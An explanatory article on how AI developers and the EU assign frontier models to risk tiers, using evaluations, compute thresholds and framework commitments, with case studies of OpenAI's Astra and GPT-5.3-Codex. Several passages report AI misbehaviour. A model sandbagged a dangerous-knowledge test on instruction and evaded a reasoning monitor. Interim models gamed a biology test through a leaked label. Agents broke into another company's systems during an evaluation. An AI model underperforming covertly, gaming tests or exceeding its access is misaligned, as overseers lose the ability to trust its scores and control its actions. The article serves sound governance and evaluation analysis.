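# Risk tiers for AI models: how evaluations set them, and whether capabilities the base tier already assumes should count again

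## What a risk tier is and what it is for

A risk tier is a predefined category of AI models that determines which safeguards and duties apply to the models in it. Developers of the most capable models, and some of the governments that regulate them, use tiers to decide how tightly to guard a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which requests it should refuse, and who may use it, if anyone. They assign tiers largely based on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, usually with help from tools, prompting or further training. Most of this work concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current ability. The harms considered are mostly large, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks on infrastructure and loss of human control over an AI system.

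After testing a new model, a developer must decide which safeguards it needs. OpenAI faced that decision in 2026 with a model called Astra. The company first judged that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its own framework. It then ran more evaluations, and *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reports its conclusion that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already decided that models at the Critical level would need stronger safeguards, so this finding meant that Astra needed them.

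Risk tiers are useful largely because they commit a company in advance. The company has to say, before a model is finished, which evaluation results would change its plans. Once the model is finished, the company has a strong incentive to decide that the model's risks are acceptable, whatever they are.

### The basic terms

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model enters a higher tier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from the developer Anthropic: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

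A model that crosses that line enters its base tier, the tier it receives before anyone considers further capabilities or circumstances. Suppose the model can also run a research project for weeks without supervision, so that an attacker needs less patience and skill. That ability is an aggravating capability if it moves the model up a tier or adds duties within its tier. Most published frameworks use neither term and instead use "thresholds" and "levels" or, in Europe, "systemic risk tiers".

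The outside baseline is what a person could already do without the model, using other tools or models. Uplift is how much the model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond that baseline. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biology evaluation that measures how much better people do with a model than with a simple internet search. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 10 of 100 novices complete a task using a search engine and 25 of 100 complete it using the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. If 22 of 100 can complete it using a rival model that is already free to download, the uplift over that baseline is only 3 points, even though the tested model's capabilities haven't changed.

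### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Setting the boundary of a risk tier requires choosing what to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three options: training compute, model capabilities, and risk itself.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A developer can forecast it before training starts and measure it easily. But it is a poor guide to danger because the link is indirect. More compute has tended to yield more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. The EU's AI Act contains a filter of this kind, a presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup>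 operations. This threshold is becoming outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, had assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have the systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

Koessler and colleagues treat capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safeguards because capabilities are relatively close to harm and developers can test for them with much less uncertainty than they can estimate risk. But capability alone doesn't determine risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared. A company that considers only whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, and not how likely that is, may set its threshold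 too strictly.

A risk threshold sets a limit directly on the likelihood and severity of harm. It might require that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. Older industries have similar limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Two such limits create three tiers, and in the middle tier operators are commonly required to cut risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

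A risk limit set in expected deaths or dollars measures every danger in the same unit, so a company can avoid guarding heavily against a small risk in biology while neglecting a larger one in cybersecurity. But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There is little incident data, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The information needed is also split between developers, who know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about likely attackers. A company also has an incentive to produce an estimate that falls just below the limit.

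Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first state how much risk it would accept. The company then builds a risk model, which maps the routes from a capability through intermediate events, such as a terrorist group obtaining a weapon, to deaths or damage. It uses the risk model to work out the level of capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it when deciding whether to train or release an AI model. Because the risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want them to inform the threshold but not determine it.

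Later work has tried to put numbers into the scheme. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm on each route of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. They work this out with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences across all routes. An invented case shows the mechanics. Without AI, 1,000 attempts a year succeed 2% of the time and cost $1 million each, which comes to $20 million. With a model's help there are 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, which comes to $45 million. The model adds $25 million of expected harm.

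Anterola and colleagues then multiply AI-enabled harm by a number that depends on how the model is released. The multiplier is 1 for access through a public online service, smaller for restricted access, and possibly larger for downloadable weights, since anyone with the weights can copy them and remove the safeguards. A multiplier of 0.2 would reduce the added $25 million to $5 million.

The method works better in some domains than in others. For cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues based their baseline on an outside estimate of about $500 billion in global damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but they chose the success rates and release multipliers themselves, for illustration. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks for the same purpose,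 linking many uncertain factors through conditional probabilities. But the thresholds in use are still largely qualitative, capability-based or both, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is a newer candidate that falls somewhere between compute and capability. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested shared limits based partly on it. On OpenAI's internal data, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki linked values below 0.8 to transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He also conceded that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity, like compute, can therefore miss part of what a tier should track.

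### Risk before safeguards and risk after them

A model may know enough to help with a biological weapon but refuse nearly every request to do so. Whether it is dangerous depends on whether one counts the refusals. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, use the standard safety engineering terms for the two levels of risk, which are inherent risk before safeguards and residual risk after them.

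Most tiers for AI models track inherent risk, if only because most are based on capability thresholds. This makes sense because developers use the tier to select safeguards. If a developer took the safeguards into account when assigning the tier, a well-protected model would be in a low tier that did not require them, and the developer could then remove them.

Safeguards also fail. Users find jailbreaks, ways of phrasing or structuring a request so that the model gives help it should refuse, and anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away. Caputo and colleagues conclude that as long as attackers can remove or get round safeguards, some extremely capable systems may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever protections their developers add. Under the European code, which reflects the same concern, signatories generally commit to giving independent evaluators access to the version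 of the model with the fewest safety measures as well as the one on the market.

Residual risk matters when a company decides whether to release a model. Under the European Commission's code, a company that finds a model's risk unacceptable withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards, and reassesses the risk before going ahead. The meaning of a tier can shift, even within one paper. Caputo and colleagues sometimes describe safeguards that a tier triggers and sometimes safeguards that move a system into a lower tier. In the second usage, the tier describes residual risk. Anyone comparing two tier schemes should check whether each one measures risk before or after safeguards.

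Ziosi and colleagues also criticize capability-based tiers because their thresholds are not directly tied to a specific accident or attack, which makes it hard to show that the attached safeguards are the right ones or strong enough.

### Capability, propensity and deployment conditions

A model's capability is what it can do. Its propensity is what it tends to do without being told to, such as deceiving its users or resisting correction. Deployment conditions are which tools the model can reach, who may use it, how closely people supervise it, and whether outsiders can download the weights. The European code lists these as separate sources of risk, with 14 kinds of capability, 10 of propensity, and 13 conditions under the heading of affordances and other sources. Signatories must define their tiers by capabilities and may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures.

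Making capability compulsory and propensity optional makes some sense, at least for misuse. An attacker who can retrain a model can change its propensities, so a regulator can learn little from its refusals about what it would do for an attacker. Propensity matters more for loss of control. A model that can evade oversight but shows no tendency to do so presents a different problem from one that tries, and a test of capability alone would score them the same.

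Deployment conditions matter in both cases, and developers often cannot assess them alone. Caputo and colleagues want tiers to reflect the skill of likely users and the wider threat environment. They suggest that government bodies supply some of this information, because an AI company is badly placed to survey malicious groups.

### The Oxford account of tiers

The memo by Caputo and colleagues, published on 16 June 2025, is the fullest general treatment of tiers. It came out of a meeting between the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, and experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. The memo treats tiers as categories of expected harm. A scheme might run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable", where each label represents a numerical range of likelihood and severity. In one example, an 85% chance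 of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm are both acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious harm are both unacceptable.

Caputo and colleagues prefer to define tiers with numbers wherever modelling can support them. Where it cannot, they would have risk managers write out a core set of harmful scenarios. A scenario that came fully true would mark the top tier, and partial signs of it would mark the lower tiers. They would define tiers by capability only where scenarios also fail. This order is close to the reverse of current practice, which relies mostly on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues share the ideal but are willing to take longer to reach it.

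The memo's best candidate for numerical tiers is cybersecurity, a mature field with established incident reporting, where small AI-enabled harms will probably show up before large ones. That looks optimistic for now, since Anterola and colleagues tried a year later and had to assume most of the inputs even in cybersecurity. Trying is still worthwhile because assumptions that are written out can at least be corrected.

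The advice on timing is firmer. A developer should classify a model repeatedly, starting before training, when the planned compute, data and design are enough for a forecast. The forecast gives a preliminary tier, and some protections, such as those against theft of the weights, should begin immediately. The developer should test the model at intervals during training to check the forecast, then again after the main training run and after the later stages that refine the model for use, allowing a margin for measurement error at each tier boundary. Classification should continue after release, because a new jailbreak, a newly skilled attacker or better software built around an old model can move it into a higher tier.

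Caputo and colleagues leave open two options for what a tier should trigger. A regulator could set a risk budget and let companies choose any safeguards that bring a model within it, or it could mandate particular safeguards for each tier regardless of cost. The budget is more flexible and encourages cheaper protections, but it depends on knowing how much each safeguard reduces risk and on trusting companies to report that honestly.

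To sort models into tiers, a developer or government must decide how to set the base tier, what can raise a model above it, and whether a capability counts if the people who defined the base tier had already assumed it. It must also decide where to divide smoothly rising test scores into separate tiers.

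## How developers assign a model to a tier

A developer assigns a tier by comparing what a model can do with thresholds it wrote down beforehand. Test scores inform the comparison but rarely settle it, because the thresholds describe real-world abilities that tests only approximate. People inside the company therefore have to use their judgment, and they sometimes put a model in a higher tier without proof that it belongs there.

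### From threat model to decision

OpenAI's process is the easiest to follow because the company has published who does what. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts by choosing which dangers to track. The company is concerned with "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a capability that could plausibly lead to such harm if tests can measure the capability and the harm would be immediate or irreversible. The harm must also be "net new", roughly meaning that people could not already cause it with older tools. The three areas that currently qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research.

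For each risk area, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how an AI model would help them, and bases the capability threshold on it. If the worry is that terrorists with little training will make a known pathogen, the threshold has to be about how much the model helps novices, and the tests should cover whatever novices find hardest. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that a lack of practical laboratory skill holds novices back, so many of its biology questions are about experiments that have gone wrong.

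OpenAI then runs two kinds of evaluation. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests that every covered model takes. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. "Deep dives" are slower and include laboratory studies, attacks by human experts and work by outside evaluators. In both, testers try to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker would. They use its strongest settings, the best supporting software they can find, and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers may also train the model further. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use a finished model.

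The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. The group weighs the scores with everything else it knows, including how far it trusts each test, and isn't bound by them. If the group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

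Meta works in the opposite direction. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, starts with the catastrophes the company wants to prevent, then identifies "threat scenarios" that could cause them and the abilities each scenario would need. Meta starts with catastrophes because it expects that list to change more slowly than the abilities of AI models. It compares each model with a "reference class" of similar ones and has no fixed set of tests. It adds tests as abilities appear, so a model that codes well enough will typically face cybersecurity tests. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the tier based on the model's risk before safeguards. They are also responsible for the later decision on release.

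OpenAI at least separates the body that recommends from the people who decide. But at both companies, outside experts only advise.

Developers don't run the full procedure on every new model. OpenAI repeats it for new frontier models, for major new agents (systems that act through software tools over many steps), and when it changes how people can use an existing model, for instance by releasing its weights. A smaller model derived from one below the first threshold usually needs no further safeguards unless there is reason to think its abilities have increased sharply. Meta gives a model with only minor modifications the same tier as the original.

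### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are the cheapest tests, and they allow a direct comparison with human experts. One virology test that OpenAI uses has 322 questions about laboratory problems, some with images. To get a question right, a model must pick out every true statement in a list and no false ones. SecureBio, which developed the test, gave it to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 55.78% for Astra. A result like that is good evidence that the model knows what specialists know, but much weaker evidence that a beginner in a laboratory could act on the model's advice.

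Agent tasks come closer to real work because they give a model tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach. In one task, the model receives data on 5,000 variants of a virus's protein shell, along with web search and a programming environment, and must predict how well another 1,100 variants will package their contents. More realistic tests can also go wrong in more ways. In another biology task, OpenAI asked models which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that exactly one was right. Some interim versions of a model worked this out from a label in the test software that contained "single_true", and OpenAI is retiring the test.

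In a simulated attack, a model must carry out a whole operation, either in a mock network or against real software running in isolation. These simulations can expose weaknesses that tests of separate tasks miss, such as an inability to change plans when a defence blocks the attack. They cost more to build and run, so there are fewer of them.

Only trials that compare novices who use the model with novices who don't measure uplift directly among these methods. OpenAI lists laboratory studies among its resource-intensive options. It could draw on earlier studies of this kind when it assessed Astra, but the new scores in its biology assessment came from question sets and computer-based tasks. It said that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

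All these tests are better at showing that a model is above a threshold than that it is below. A working exploit proves that a model can write one, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the model badly or that it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested how well Astra could sandbag by telling it to score low on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide the sandbagging, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it got wrong on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of those from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

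OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they aren't evidence that it underperformed of its own accord. But anyone who places a model in a lower tier because of low scores is assuming that the model tried to do well.

### The thresholds themselves

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In its summary, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. The full definitions differ by area.

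In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class. It is also Critical if, once connected to equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

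In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up operations, for example by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. A model is Critical if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical, real-world systems without human intervention. Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

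For AI self-improvement, a model is rated High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against those researchers' work in 2024. It is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude that it can if the model is a superhuman research agent, or if it speeds up research so that a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months.

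These definitions are more precise than most, but they still depend on words such as "meaningful" and "many". A tester can count the systems a model has broken into, but someone else has to decide whether that number qualifies as "many".

Meta assigns models to three tiers according to how much they would add to a threat scenario. In one cybersecurity scenario, a model automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. Meta rates a model high if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any of Meta's threat scenarios. It rates a model critical if continued development alone could do so, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the setting where it plans to deploy the model.

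The part about reducing the risk doesn't fit well with the rest of Meta's scheme. Meta says its tiers describe risk before safeguards, yet a model can avoid meeting this part of the critical definition if safeguards would work. The security rule is also odd, because Meta promises heightened controls for a critical model only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", but doesn't put that limit on the stronger controls it promises to prevent theft of a high model's weights.

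| Developer | Tiers | Domains | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two: High and Critical | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High: a significant increase in an existing route to severe harm. Critical: a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: adequate safeguards during development as well |
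| Meta | Three: moderate or lower, high, critical | Cybersecurity; chemistry and biology; loss of control | High: deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Critical: development could do so, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | High: release only once safeguards cut the risk to moderate or lower. Critical: the same, and development continues only if the risk is acceptable |

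Other developers set comparable thresholds under different names. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one. Shanghai AI Laboratory instead draws two lines, a yellow one as an early warning and a red one at the risk it considers intolerable. Models in the green zone can be released routinely, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and development or deployment should stop for those in the red zone.

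### GPT-5.3-Codex and the precautionary High

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software, it described the model as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and predicted that its models would soon cross the High threshold. It gave the next model the same rating in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*. OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to the model after that, GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, and applied the safeguards for that tier.

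OpenAI did so as a precaution, writing that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling it the company's first model that "hits" High.

An outside test by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' security abilities, gives some idea of why the case was hard. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex was strong on bounded tasks, such as spotting a misconfigured system or explaining a flaw, but weak at long-range planning and avoiding detection. The model completed none of the scenarios in a test called CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as a "conservative deployment posture" that early-warning scores can trigger.

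A model that finishes no scenario probably can't automate whole operations against defended targets, which is one way to meet OpenAI's definition. The other way is to automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Irregular thought GPT-5.3-Codex eased bottlenecks in that kind of work, particularly for moderately skilled users, but no score could show whether it eased them enough to count as removing them.

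So this decision was mostly judgement. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could no longer show that the model was below the High threshold. Treating a doubtful model as High makes sense if releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be worse than adding safeguards to a harmless one. But "High" now covers both models that have demonstrated the ability and models for which the company couldn't rule it out, so a reader who counts High models to measure progress in AI will mix the two.

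### Astra and the Critical cybersecurity threshold

Six months later OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt about the next level up. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a view it had reached the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments.

In February, OpenAI treated a model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that tier. In August, it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, but it did not yet designate the model as Critical. It did tighten security around Astra's weights, restrict the model's access to networks and tools, and pause internal work with Astra that failed to meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring all uses in which Astra could act through tools.

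The difference in treatment is probably related to the consequences of each rating. A High rating requires safeguards that OpenAI had already prepared. For a Critical model, the 2025 framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, pointed out that the company had not specified them at the time. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

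In August, OpenAI paused some of its training. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training continued. The possible Critical rating was only one reason. OpenAI was also repairing weaknesses exposed in July, when its agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is hard to say how much OpenAI would have paused for the rating alone.

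On 1 September OpenAI moved Astra to Critical. It gave several kinds of evidence in *Path to Astra*, and they don't all bear equally on the definition:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI itself worried that the model might have seen material from this test in training. In any case, the Critical definition concerns flaws that nobody has reported.
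- OpenAI then built a fresh version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. While working on these tasks it also found and used two flaws that were previously unknown.
- In assessments led by human experts, Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both. In the browser it combined them into an attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

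The expert-led work looks decisive because it matches the threshold's wording most closely, but it doesn't fully show that Astra meets the definition. The definition requires zero-day exploits of all severity levels in "many" hardened critical systems, while the announcement describes success against one browser and one operating system, plus the V8 results. The definition also requires the model to work without human intervention, and OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how much guidance the experts gave. OpenAI extrapolated from these results to conclude that Astra could do the same across many systems. That was reasonable, because waiting for a model to break into a long list of critical systems would defeat the purpose of having a threshold.

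In September OpenAI had working attacks, which were much stronger evidence than it had for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, when it acted on a possibility it couldn't rule out. Reducing the role of judgement further would require specifying in advance how many systems, and of which kinds, a model must break before it counts as Critical.

OpenAI relied more on judgement in the next step, which was to decide whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It announced that they were when it announced the Critical rating. It said the safeguards for such a model must stop malicious users from developing zero-day exploits or carrying out attacks, and must also detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. This is the closest the announcement comes to a standard for Critical models, and OpenAI published it together with its own finding that Astra met it. The company had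 already restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it rated Astra Critical. Outsiders had no earlier text to check either decision against.

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes protections for each stage, including sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company applied its Critical label again, to a specialist security model whose predecessor it had rated High. OpenAI says its researchers used the new model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. It says the model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws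 in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Such results reduce the need to extrapolate when assigning a tier.

### High but not Critical in biology

A developer can place the same model in different tiers for different dangers. OpenAI placed Astra at High in biology and chemistry, below Critical, but found that it did not reach High in AI self-improvement. The company published the scores behind the biology decision. It used four tests for the High threshold and based each indicative threshold on the performance of human experts.

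| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra refused many of the questions because OpenAI had trained it to be careful with biology. A refusal is little evidence of what the model knows, so OpenAI counts each one as correct to get the upper bound in the last column. Astra passed three of the four thresholds on that basis, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution.

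Astra's passes on three of the four tests are weaker evidence than they seem. It passes the tacit knowledge test only because of the refusals. Its true ability could be anywhere from 63% to 90%, and the threshold falls within that range. OpenAI also thinks that this test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between strong models, and is considering retiring both. That would leave two tests with opposite results. The precautionary rating is still sensible, but the scores didn't require it.

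For the Critical threshold OpenAI used four computer-based tests of biological design, three of them new. Astra fell short on all of them:

- In predicting how well variants of a viral shell package their contents, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529.
- In predicting how mutations affect a human protein, it scored 0.40 against 0.60.
- In predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, it scored 0.42 against 0.75. A version trained to be purely helpful, without the usual refusals, reached 0.45.
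- In predicting how a bacterial virus and its host's DNA would evolve together, it scored 13.13, where lower is better and the threshold was 9.40. The purely helpful version scored 12.58.

OpenAI concluded from these results that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical. Astra missed most of the thresholds by a clear margin, which gives that conclusion some support. But these thresholds have a weaker basis than those in the table, because no group of human experts had taken the tests. For the three new tests, OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside specialists, and it acknowledged that choosing a number was difficult. Astra would have passed the viral shell test if OpenAI had set the threshold at 0.5. The tests also cover only part of the definition of Critical. They measure design ability, but a model can also be Critical if it can complete the synthesis of a dangerous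 agent without human help.

OpenAI handled doubt differently at the two levels. It rated Astra High despite mixed evidence, but rated it below Critical because no test result had crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes all its evaluations as lower bounds on what a model can do. If that is right, the four misses make Critical capability unlikely but don't rule it out. In cybersecurity, the company acted because it could not rule out a capability. The misses were large enough to justify a different decision here, but OpenAI has published no rule for how large a miss has to be.

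Anthropic made a similar division in September 2026, when it placed its model Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not at CB-2.

### How outside reviewers grade the frameworks

If so much depends on judgement, outsiders need to know what a company has committed to. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers gave reasons for each score, with quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

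Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard can't be the only reason for the low scores. The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Companies could copy much of that governance practice from other industries without new science.

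The main criticism is that the commitments are too vague to hold companies to. Companies write that they "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate", often about the most important decisions, such as whether to pause development. It is frequently unclear who has final authority. Many companies promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now, and some have weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

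Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to start by stating how much risk they would accept, but no company scored above 25% on doing so. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm by the number of deaths or dollars lost, but its definition doesn't include a probability of that harm that the company would consider too high.

Astra offers a fair test of this criticism. Someone who had read OpenAI's framework in July 2026 could have predicted that a possible Critical rating would bring tighter security and some kind of pause, but not which training would stop, for how long, or what would allow it to resume. This suggests that the framework constrained OpenAI only loosely and left the company to decide the terms of the constraint during the event.

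There are good reasons to be cautious about the percentages. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company may also behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a young field without the decades of practice that other industries have had.

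Some of the scores are also out of date. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only four companies, not including Meta, received any credit. Meta's second framework now gives that responsibility to the Director of Alignment and Risk. This is an improvement on paper, but the director reports to the Chief AI Officer, who also runs the process that leads to release.

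## How laws and governments assign a model to a tier

A company that writes its own thresholds can also decide how to interpret them. Governments could prevent this by setting the thresholds themselves, and some have begun to. So far, the main laws sort models largely by the amount of computation used in training, because a company can calculate it and a regulator can check it. These laws rely less on test results than the companies' own frameworks do.

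### The EU AI Act's two levels

The EU's AI Act has two levels for general-purpose models. At the ordinary level, a provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must generally keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it (including by attacking it as an adversary would), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

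EU law places a model in the upper level if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with each other, whereas OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. The EU definition keeps up with the technology, but it depends more on the state of the industry than on how dangerous a model is. A model that falls two years behind the leaders might no longer meet the definition, although it could help an attacker just as much as before.

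Article 51 of the Act refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, for establishing whether a model has high-impact capabilities. It contains no particular benchmark or score. It does contain the compute presumption, under which a model counts as having these capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. A common rule of thumb for language models is

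C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (the learned weights) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the presumption would apply. With half as many parameters and the same data, it would take 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> and the presumption wouldn't apply.

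The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after learning that the model will meet it. Developers plan their computing months ahead, so a provider may have to notify the Commission before the model exists.

The provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It must show that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the upper level. Low test scores would be natural evidence to offer, but a provider seeking a lower classification has little reason to draw out its model's full capabilities in testing.

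The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption doesn't cover. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
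- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

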